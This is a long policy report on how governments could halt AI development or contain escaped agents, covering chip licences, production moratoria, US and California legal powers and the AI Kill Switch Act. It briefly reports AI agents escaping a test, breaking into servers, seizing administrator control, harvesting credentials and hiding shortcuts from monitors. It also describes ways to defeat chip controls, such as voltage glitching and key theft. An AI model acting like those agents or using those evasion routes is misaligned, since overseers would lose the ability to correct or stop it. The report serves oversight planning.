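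Buyers might also turn to other suppliers. CSIS suggests that companies in countries such as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit if customers see their products as less political. The CAIS Action Fund expects the opposite, because without location checks the US government must either restrict exports broadly, which increases demand for Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. If buyers switched to an unregistered supplier, their next chips would be missing from the register, which would be worse for a halt than the lost sales.

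CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that demand for AI chips exceeds supply and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build, which gives the United States more leverage. Buyers who are waiting for chips are more likely to accept registration as a condition of delivery. That leverage will shrink as rival suppliers expand, so governments have a better chance of requiring registration now than after the shortage ends.

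## Controls built into chips and a stop to chip production

A control built into an AI chip could stop the chip even if officials can't find it to unplug it. Engineers could design AI chips to work only with an operating licence, a digital permission that expires unless an authority renews it. To halt the chips, the authority would stop issuing renewals, and each chip would stop when its last licence ran out, wherever it was. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains that the control has to work through expiry because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place that may have no internet connection.

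Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features built into a chip that report on or limit how it is used. Operating licences and location checks are two examples. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed operating licences mainly to enforce export controls. It compared them to the keys that unlock paid software, and noted that leading firms' chips already had many of the necessary features.

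### How an operating licence works

Petrie's design places thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout each chip. Every block controls something simple but essential, such as a switch that routes data. The process has five steps:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero, so the chip can't do any useful work.
2. Each block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends these numbers to the authority.
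3. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence for each number and sends the licences back.
4. Each block checks the signature with a matching public key, which the factory has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip, and the chip's calculations fail.

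The random number prevents an owner from using an old licence twice. The public key can check a signature but can't create one, so someone who takes the chip apart won't find a secret for forging licences. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. 10,000 blocks would need only about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, the predecessor of the H200.

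The length of the licence determines how fast a halt takes effect. If licences last seven days and owners renew on different days, half the chips will stop within three and a half days of the last renewal, and the rest within seven. Shorter licences would stop them sooner, but a broken network link could then shut down a data centre by accident. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time to restore the connection or deliver new licences by satellite or on a storage device. A halt that takes days is fast enough for a pause or a moratorium, but much too slow for an emergency shutdown.

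An expired chip could also slow down instead of stopping. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND proposal in which the chip's performance would fall to 1% of normal. A site with 100,000 chips would then have the computing power of 1,000, and a three-month training run would take 25 years. But at 16 chips per copy, the site could still run the equivalent of 62 full-speed copies of an escaped model. Slowing the chips may therefore be enough to halt training, but not to contain an escaped model, which requires a full stop.

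A basic licence applies to everything a chip does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more selective control. A second, simpler processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and could read the data and instructions going in and out. A sealed enclosure would protect both. If someone tried to open it, the device would wipe its secret keys, and it could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. With this device, governments could require a licence only for training runs above a set size, so a hospital could keep running its model.

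Measuring a training run across thousands of chips is difficult because the chips constantly pass results back and forth. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. A simple running total would count the first 2,000 twice and reach 5,000. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes attaching a separate count for each chip to the data. An owner might also stop just below the limit, save the partly trained model and load it again as if it were new data. To slow this down, the chips could refuse unverified data until it was three months old. A run ten times over the limit would then take at least 30 months.

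A processor cannot detect why someone is running a program. For example, searching software for flaws involves the same computation whether the user plans to fix them or exploit them.

### What existing chips can do

Some chips already in data centres could probably enforce a basic licence after an update to their firmware, the low-level code that runs on the device itself. Petrie and Aarne think modified firmware could require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. According to Ansari, the H100 has secret keys that the manufacturer fused into it, a check that its firmware has a valid signature, and counters for the operations it performs. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

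Firmware licences have three weaknesses. A chip accepts only firmware signed by its designer, so regulators would need the designer's help. Owners also have to install the update, and a smuggler whose chips work well has no reason to. Someone with physical access may also be able to make the chip accept unauthorised firmware by disturbing its voltage just as it checks the signature.

Firmware controls may still be good enough for American cloud companies, which would have a lot to lose if they were caught tampering. They would be much weaker against a government that had seized the chips and didn't care about being caught.

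Engineers could also add parts to servers already in use. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, which passes data between servers. Operators can replace it without replacing the AI chip, and Amazon already fits its own network cards in some Nvidia systems. Seals and cameras could show whether anyone had tampered with the equipment.

| Approach | What it could do | Main weakness | Time needed |
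|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Produce signed records of the programs a server has run | The owner can run something else | Limited versions exist |
| Firmware | Require a licence on chips already sold | Owners may not install it | Months at best, more likely years |
| Added parts | Check data passing between servers and reveal tampering | Inspectors have to visit, and owners might disconnect the part | One to three years |
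| New chips | Enforce licences even against a skilled attacker | Older chips remain outside the system | About four to eight years to displace older chips |

Existing prototypes cover only parts of the system. Wired (2024) reported that in November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the start-up Mithril Security used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of a model. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors a chip's power use in fine detail. The CAIS Action Fund points to working location checks on H100 chips. In April 2026 Ansari still classed built-in off-switches as a plausible technology with no working prototype.

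### How long new chips would take

**Design** comes first. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the controls secure enough. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add them to all leading chip designs. They think outside engineers could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million, so money isn't the main obstacle, but those engineers would still need the chip designers' cooperation to get it into data centres.

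**Security testing** has to happen before mass production because nobody can patch a flaw in the circuits afterwards. Rival governments would want to take apart a random sample of chips and compare them with the published design. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) found that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering during design and manufacture, so testers would have to combine several. Protecting the finished chip is also hard. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices on the market had the highest US government rating for physical security. All four were specialised security processors, and an enclosure for AI chips would have to let out far more heat.

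**Production** then adds months for each trial batch.

Replacing the old stock is the last stage. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing steadily at that rate, the total computing power ever sold grows just as fast. The share with the control after *t* years is then:

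share = 1 − 1 ÷ 2.5ᵗ

| Years after the control is introduced | Sales grow 2.5-fold a year, all new chips have the control | Sales grow 1.5-fold a year, all new chips have the control | Sales grow 2.5-fold a year, half of new computing power has the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 84% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 94% | 70% | 47% |

These figures measure computing power, so one powerful new chip can count for more than several old ones. They also don't account for chips being retired. The first column applies only if every manufacturer takes part, including those in China. If makers of half the new computing power stayed out, the share could never pass 50%.

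Even in the best case, uncontrolled chips remain usable until they fail. The 6% of computing power still uncontrolled after three years is all the computing power that existed on the day the control was introduced. That amount will be larger than today's, because ordinary chips keep selling while engineers design the new ones. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the uncontrolled stock would be four times today's after 18 months of design and 39 times after four years. Petrie and Aarne doubt that such growth can continue past 2030, partly because of the electricity it would require.

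By one calculation, based on an older estimate of growth, a new generation of chips takes 2.7 to 3.9 years to make the previous one useless for frontier development. Design time brings the total to 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started designing chips with built-in controls in December 2026, those chips would replace older ones in frontier development sometime between August 2030 and late 2034. A halt could delay this replacement. Older chips become useless at the frontier because competitors have better ones, but once a halt freezes the frontier, a secret project could keep using old chips for years.

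Building controls into chips would take longer than any plausible warning time, so these controls are a long-lead part. They could also be dormant, since CNAS notes that governments needn't use them as soon as they are in the chips. Licences would still have to be fairly short in normal times. If an authority routinely issued one-year licences, it might have to wait a year for the last chip to stop. With six months' warning and one month to decide, the longest useful licence would be five months.

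### Objections to a built-in kill switch

In August 2025 Nvidia published a blog post against controls built into chips, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It calls a kill switch "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. The company also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government backdoor access. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and its existence damaged users' trust. Nvidia adds that its own processors are used in CT scanners and air-traffic radar.

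The objection about scanners is the easiest to answer, because CNAS would put licences mainly on data centre AI chips. A licence's design could also be public, and the owner would know when it expired. Months before Nvidia's post, CNAS (2024) cited Apple's Secure Enclave as a built-in control that serves the customer. The module blocks unauthorised operating systems and helps deter theft.

Nvidia's worry about a single point of failure is harder to dismiss. Someone who stole the signing key could license any chip and defeat the halt, and someone who destroyed every copy of the key could permanently disable all the chips. Petrie proposes keeping backups of the key in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign each licence.

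Requiring more signatures makes a licence harder to forge but easier to block. If a licence needs three of five signatures, a thief must obtain three keys to forge one, and a saboteur must destroy three to block one. If it needs all five, the thief must obtain all five keys, but the saboteur can stop every chip by destroying any one of them. In general, when a licence needs *k* of *n* signatures, forging one takes *k* stolen keys and blocking one takes *n* − *k* + 1 missing keys.

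The same applies to governments. If five countries must all sign, any one of them could impose a worldwide halt by withholding its signature. A halt would then be very easy both to start and to use as a threat. *Resourced Authority*, a 2026 paper on governing AI agents, says that whoever holds the signing key is the real authority.

Keeping the keys offline would be safest, especially since OpenAI's escaped agents were good at finding credentials. But a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day, would need two billion signatures a day. Only an automated system could produce that many, and an attacker could try to break into it. People might approve each day's batch by hand, but they would still be relying on the computer that signs it.

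Foreign buyers also have reasons to object. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reported that China's internet regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, and that Nvidia's chief security officer denied having built one. Building a licence system into chips would confirm the suspicion. Ansari thinks many states would not accept one authority being able to disable their chips. Petrie and colleagues admit that a worldwide system for controlling compute could be badly abused, and they would require several major states to approve its rules. They also suggest guaranteeing some uses that nobody could revoke. That would reassure hospitals and smaller countries, but a security flaw in the guaranteed part might be impossible to fix without the owners' cooperation.

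US lawmakers have been cautious too. In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The draft Chip Security Act that CSIS analysed kept the tracking but prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and left the question of slowing chips down to a later study. Nvidia has since accepted more responsibility for finding smuggled chips. Huang told senators on 3 December that no company could stop smuggling alone and promised to share information with the government (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software reports on chips but doesn't stop them, so nobody has yet started the long process of building licensing into new chips.

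### Stopping chip production

Governments could halt production of new AI chips instead of adding controls to them. Barnett and colleagues call this a chip production moratorium. It requires little new technology because advanced chip factories are few, large, expensive and fragile. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen such factories in 2023, most owned by TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. A rival could use satellite images and electricity records to check that a factory had shut down, without learning anything about what existing chips were computing.

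A moratorium on chip production would stop the world's computing power from growing. Without one, at 2.5-fold growth a year, the world would have almost 16 times as much after three years. Under a moratorium, the total would slowly shrink as chips failed. If 10% failed each year, 59% would be left after five years.

Halting chip production would not stop anyone from using existing chips. An escaped model could keep running, and developers could keep training. A company that normally trains a model on 100,000 chips for three months could train for two years instead and use eight times as much compute. If four such companies pooled their chips, they could use 32 times as much. Better algorithms would also let the same chips produce more capable models.

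In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues wrote that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on existing chips or research, but stressed that it would have to begin soon. At 2.5-fold growth, the world's AI computing power has more than tripled since then. AI also does much more of the research now, so algorithms may improve faster than Barnett and colleagues expected. Both changes make it less likely that a moratorium would be enough by itself.

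A government with the legal power could still order the chip factories on its territory to stop within days. Officials would need rules for half-finished chips and for chips in storage, such as the H200s reported in Hong Kong. Getting the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and China to agree would take much longer. Barnett and colleagues suggest that one country might impose a moratorium alone as a last resort. A country that controlled essential machines and spare parts might do this by withholding them, but factories could keep running for a while on the equipment they had. Sabotage would stop them faster but could start a war.

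Shutting whole factories would be a crude way to halt AI, since many also make processors for phones and ordinary computers. Inspectors could let that work continue and block only AI chips, but they would need regular access to the production lines. Governments could also target high-bandwidth memory, which Petrie and Aarne describe as difficult to manufacture and an important part of all leading AI chips. Phones and most personal computers use other kinds of memory, so restricting it would disrupt them much less. A milder option is a production cap, which Al Ramiah and colleagues include in their plans for a pause.

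A complete stop would also prevent new chips from replacing old ones. If it began one year after manufacturers introduced built-in controls, 40% of the world's AI computing power would come from chips without them until those chips failed. Governments could avoid this by letting factories make controlled chips only in exchange for old ones. Since the factories would have produced the other 60% in a year, they could replace the 40% in about eight months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the new chips contained working controls, and owners of smuggled chips would be unlikely to hand them in.

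## Legal authority and the people who would carry out an order

A US president who wanted to halt AI tomorrow could probably get the largest American developers to withdraw particular models within hours. Stopping all AI development in the country would be much harder, because Congress has never passed a law that clearly authorises it. The president would have to stretch laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as sanctions and wartime production.

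Companies might obey even an order with a weak legal basis, at least for a while. In April 1952 President Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The government held the mills for nearly all of the eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to take them. That would be long enough for an emergency shutdown, but not for a pause lasting months.

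### What the existing laws reach

The times in the table are rough estimates for issuing an order, not for carrying it out.

| Power | What it reaches | Time to issue | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency economic powers | Dealings in which foreigners have an interest | A day | Purely American development |
| Export controls | Foreigners' access to sensitive technology | A day | Use by Americans |
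| Defense Production Act | Scarce goods and services, and companies' information | Days to weeks | No express power to stop work |
| Communications Act | Carriers' networks | Days | Untested on the internet |
| Federal Power Act | Utilities and grid operators | Hours to days | Meant to protect the electricity supply |
| Court order | Named defendants and those who help them | Hours to days | Needs a legal claim and a known defendant |

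The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 applies to threats that come largely from abroad. It would work much better against a Chinese developer that rents American chips than against an American company that trains a model on its own. The act also exempts informational materials. In 2020 federal judges blocked orders against the video app TikTok partly because of that exemption, and a chatbot company could try the same argument.

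Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a president can make companies put national defence orders first and can allocate scarce goods and services. A president might reserve most of the country's AI chips for defensive work, which would displace training runs. But a court might object that a law for increasing production doesn't authorise shutting it down. The act's power to demand information is less open to challenge. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs, in an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Officials could use the same power to start a register of chips if it is in force when they need it, but most of the act expires unless Congress renews it.

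The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of one, but lawyers disagree about whether those facilities include the internet. The emergency provisions of the Federal Power Act exist mostly to keep electricity flowing, though a 2015 amendment also allows emergency orders to protect the grid from cyberattacks. The amendment might justify disconnecting a data centre if an AI there was attacking power stations, but probably not if it was attacking hospitals.

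A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, and it can last up to 14 days. In April 2011 the Justice Department used one against Coreflood, malicious software that had infected about two million computers. The order let the government replace the criminals' control servers with its own and send infected machines a command to stop the program. This worked because Coreflood depended on commands from those servers. An AI agent with its own copy of the weights might not depend on anything the government could seize.

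A president could probably use these laws on the first day to cut off foreigners' access to American models, cancel foreign developers' cloud contracts and ask a judge to order a known group of servers disconnected. But none of the laws clearly lets anyone order an American company to stop training a model on its own chips with American staff.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The Commerce Department needed only a letter to issue the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shows how fast officials can improvise. Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had complained of a "slow and rickety policy apparatus" (Hendrix, 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*).

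Commerce has not published the letter or its legal basis. Rozenshtein (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026) thinks it most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations under that Act treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. They also allow "is informed" letters, which impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to chip exporters over activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, but had never sent one this broad.

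Whether the order was lawful depends partly on what it controlled. Rozenshtein considers a model's weights the best fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The government could also argue that dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack, are controlled technology. Anthropic described the order as a ban on all foreign access, which is the hardest version to defend. Export controls have not traditionally covered the remote use of American software, and in January the House passed a bill that would extend them to cover it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also reported doubts about whether the government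 can dictate who uses an AI system.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger, and no independent body had the job of deciding who was right. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, making a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

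Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited set of vetted users, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the order hurt the people who defend computer systems, because they lost access to the models too.

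The episode is good evidence that a government can get a cooperative company to withdraw a model in an evening. It is much weaker evidence that a government has the legal power to halt AI, because no judge ruled on the order during the 18 days it lasted. American customers lost access only because Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality, so a company with good identity checks could have kept serving them. The order also didn't stop Anthropic from training new models, although a longer ban on foreign employees' access might have slowed its research considerably.

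### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

A new statute could replace this kind of improvisation. On 23 July 2026, Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) power over the largest AI systems. A system counts as "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices, and if the company offers it to third parties and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

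Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, DHS would have to update these definitions and issue rules that require covered companies to maintain the ability to:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down

DHS would have to consider a graduated approach, in which a company might first slow a system, disable one capability or move customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

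DHS could issue an order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill's definition covers interference with a lawful shutdown, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It also covers a system hiding its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitor, and a loss of control, including when a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

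Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to carry out the order, preserve the weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm to DHS that it had complied. DHS would check this through an audit, an inspection or other evidence.

A company would have 48 hours to petition DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. DHS would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that petitioned at the last moment might not get an answer until seven days after the order. Companies would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order.

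Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an order up to $20 million a day. The larger penalty would be ruinous for a company that earns $500 million a year from the technology, or about $1.4 million a day. A company that earns $50 billion a year would lose only about 15% of its daily revenue, so it might choose to pay for a few days while it fought the order. DHS could impose a penalty only after notice and a chance for a hearing, but the Attorney General could ask a court to intervene sooner.

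The 90-day deadline for the rules is ambitious. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that would write them, took just over two years to propose rules under a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. The bill's emergency power doesn't appear to depend on the new rules, so DHS could perhaps issue an order before the rules exist, but the companies receiving it would not yet have been required to build a switch.

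### Where the bill falls short

The bill would have been little help against the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. DHS could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and it doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, which may explain why it fits the incident poorly.

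The bill also wouldn't solve the problem of the rogue agent on leased servers in the Brown University scenario. The firm that runs the agent is probably too small to meet the revenue test. The developer may be large enough, but it doesn't control the firm's copy. The bill gives DHS no new power over the company that runs the data centre.

A newly released model might also fall outside the definition. If the revenue test applies to each system separately, a model launched in March 2027 could not qualify before January 2028, because it would have earned nothing in 2026. DHS could read the test more broadly or change the definition by rule, but a company facing an emergency order would have a strong incentive to dispute that.

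The requirement that an incident has already occurred is a larger problem for a halt. If a test showed that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, DHS could not order anyone to withdraw it until something had gone wrong outside testing. Once a system is in use, however, the definition of an incident is very broad. An agent that hides a shortcut from its monitor has arguably caused a covered incident, even if nobody was harmed. DHS might have grounds for an order every week, and would have to rely on the requirement that its response be proportionate.

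Congress could fix some of these gaps with a few lines that cover models in internal use, let DHS act on a credible and imminent risk, and extend orders to data centre operators. Turning the bill into a power to halt development would be harder, because its list of required abilities covers running a system and giving people access to it, but not training. DW adds that even if the bill passes, it will depend on private companies' cooperation.

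In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before its term ended in early January. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, but in a House his party will control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* quotes two AI safety groups that support the bill, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI.

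### Other bills in Congress

Several other proposals would allow earlier action or go further. Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the outline includes emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". That wording, unlike the Kill Switch Act's, could cover a danger revealed by a test. But the outline doesn't specify what evidence would be enough, so officials would have to work that out during an emergency.

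*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Blocking a model's release is easier than recalling it later, because no hospital or business depends on it yet. But blocking the release wouldn't stop the company from using the model internally.

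The FRONTIER Act, from Reps. Obernolte and Trahan, is mainly about oversight. Its sponsors plan a revised version that would include a new Office of AI Security, wider incident reporting and penalties for near misses. These changes could give earlier warning and create a federal office whose staff understand the evidence, but they wouldn't give anyone the power to halt AI.

Only one of the proposals, from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, amounts to a halt. They want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development temporarily. Their bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Such a law would remove most doubt about a president's authority inside the United States. The new department would still have to hire inspectors and find the chips. The Department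 of Homeland Security opened less than four months after Congress created it in 2002, but it brought together 22 existing agencies and their staff.

Congress has been slow to pass even the milder bills. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that legislation had almost no chance of passing before the November elections, even though the summer's incidents had given lawmakers an obvious reason to act two months earlier.

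### California's plan

California may act first. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. According to a California Assembly analysis, the July 2025 version of SB 53, the bill's successor, would require developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model, but not to maintain that ability.

Newsom changed his mind after the incidents of summer 2026. On 18 September he signed executive order N-9-26, which told two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. According to Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (2026), he asked how to require a kill switch, have outsiders evaluate models, and make companies report more kinds of loss of control. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California,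 2026) named four advisers and said the state was considering placing independent reviewers inside AI companies.

The recommendations, released on 18 November, include authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, containment procedures verified by outsiders, and a power to cap the use of AI to improve AI (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The cap could apply to work inside a laboratory, which the federal Kill Switch Act largely does not cover. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would give officials some basis for setting the cap.

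Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) says the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system. Developers would have to demonstrate that they could shut down their models, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident. Even 48 hours is too long when an agent has escaped, so the effort to stop it would have to rely on a phone call instead of a formal report.

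None of this is law yet. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly on shutdown authority. A California law passed in 2027 would usually take effect in January 2028, but legislators could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in each house.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so a state order could reach the people who can shut systems down even if the chips are in Texas. But a company might argue that one state can't regulate the whole country's AI, and Congress could override the state's law. The first version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing some new obligations on developers. Its sponsors now propose to keep state laws that give more protection.

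### Pauses that companies agree among themselves

Companies might stop sooner than any legislature could make them. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, proposed "coordinated pausing". If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its work and notify other developers, who would pause similar work. All of them would resume once adequate precautions were in place. Alaga and Schuett considered four versions: a purely voluntary one, one based on an agreement between developers, one using a shared auditor and one required by law. They warned that some versions might break antitrust law.

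That warning became practical in September 2026, after several industry leaders endorsed Amodei's call for slower progress. American antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit output, and a joint promise to delay new models might count as such an agreement.

Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to pause together. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, such bidding would lead to unsafe work. Each company can still pause by itself and say publicly that it would like others to do the same. The legal risk grows when executives discuss dates with rivals or make their pause conditional on a rival's.

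Most companies would want to pause only if their competitors did too, because a company that stops alone loses customers. Companies can describe a joint plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue them under antitrust law. An answer often takes months, but early in the COVID-19 pandemic the government promised answers within seven days for projects related to public health. Customers could still sue even if the answer were favourable.

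The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power for medical supplies in 2020. It held a public meeting on a draft in May, and the agreement took effect in August. Those three months would use up much of a short warning period, so officials and companies could write an agreement to pause now and leave it inactive until it is needed. It would have to define which test results trigger a pause, what work stops and who can end it. Government observers could attend the meetings to make sure nobody discussed prices.

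### The people behind an order

A president with every power on this list would still need people to assess the evidence and call the right companies. Given the gaps RAND found in its 2025 study of preparedness for loss of control, an official who gets an alarming call from a company at night may have no agreed standard for judging it and nobody else to ask.

A government duty desk with a technical specialist, a lawyer and a company liaison on shift at all times would need about 15 people, because covering each seat around the clock takes about five after allowing for leave and training. Federal agencies take around 100 days to hire someone, and a top-secret clearance often takes more than six months. With a few months of training, a desk started from nothing would take about a year to work properly. That is longer than many plausible warning times, so experienced staff need to be in place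 in advance.

The government could shorten this by borrowing staff who already have clearances, from the National Security Agency, the national laboratories and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Some could start within days. But there are few of them, and an AI emergency might make the work they leave behind more urgent. CISA, which would issue orders under the Kill Switch Act, lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

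The technical specialists are the hardest to find, because they need to understand frontier models well enough to challenge a developer's account, and developers pay far more than the government does. Independent evaluators have some of these specialists, but Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. The state's advisers suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own.

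Collecting contacts and drafting the orders each take only weeks. Lawyers could prepare a restraining order, an export-control letter and a request to a cloud provider, leaving blanks for the system's name and the evidence. They would still have to persuade a judge, but they would already know which statute to cite.

Exercises take longer than they seem to, because one is not enough. The first can happen within a month or two and will probably reveal that someone's phone number is wrong or that two agencies each expect the other to act. Fixing these problems and repeating the exercise takes months. People also leave, and if a third of the participants change jobs each year, only 44% will still be there after two years. Unlike the air traffic controllers of 2001, officials who might halt AI have no daily practice, so they would need to rehearse at least once or twice a year.

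A good exercise would include the most senior people, since they are the most likely cause of delay. Under the Kill Switch Act, one cabinet secretary would have to consult another and the head of national intelligence before issuing an order. If any of them can't be reached, a deputy must already have authority to respond. The exercise should also include a false alarm, a forged order and a company that refuses to comply.

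### Who decides, and when a halt is justified

Even with trained staff, someone has to be responsible for the decision. Frazier and co-author Lisa Klaassen warned in October that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Current proposals differ on these questions. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would act after an incident, while the SAFE AI Act would base the decision on present danger, and California would act when a company refuses to.

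Critics such as the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) reject the whole idea and attack the bill as a response to science fiction. The scenarios look less fanciful after July, when agents took administrator control of the machines they were running on. But a switch can do harm if misused, and a single official who can shut down any large AI system would be an obvious target for hackers and political pressure.

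People had reasons to worry that politics influenced the June order. The government was already fighting Anthropic over military contracts, and Rozenshtein notes that it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves that officials acted in bad faith, but it was impossible to tell because the letter was unpublished. Amodei supports a power to block dangerous models, but wants it to depend on a third-party assessment and include protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process.

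Speed and fairness conflict less if the first order is short. A duty officer might be able to freeze one named system for six hours on a single credible report. The head of the agency could extend the freeze to three days if independent specialists confirmed the danger, and a longer order would need a judge. If nine out of ten alarms were false, ten six-hour freezes would cause 54 hours of needless disruption, while ten week-long shutdowns would cause 63 days. A short first order would let officials act on weaker evidence, which matters most when an agent may be copying itself.

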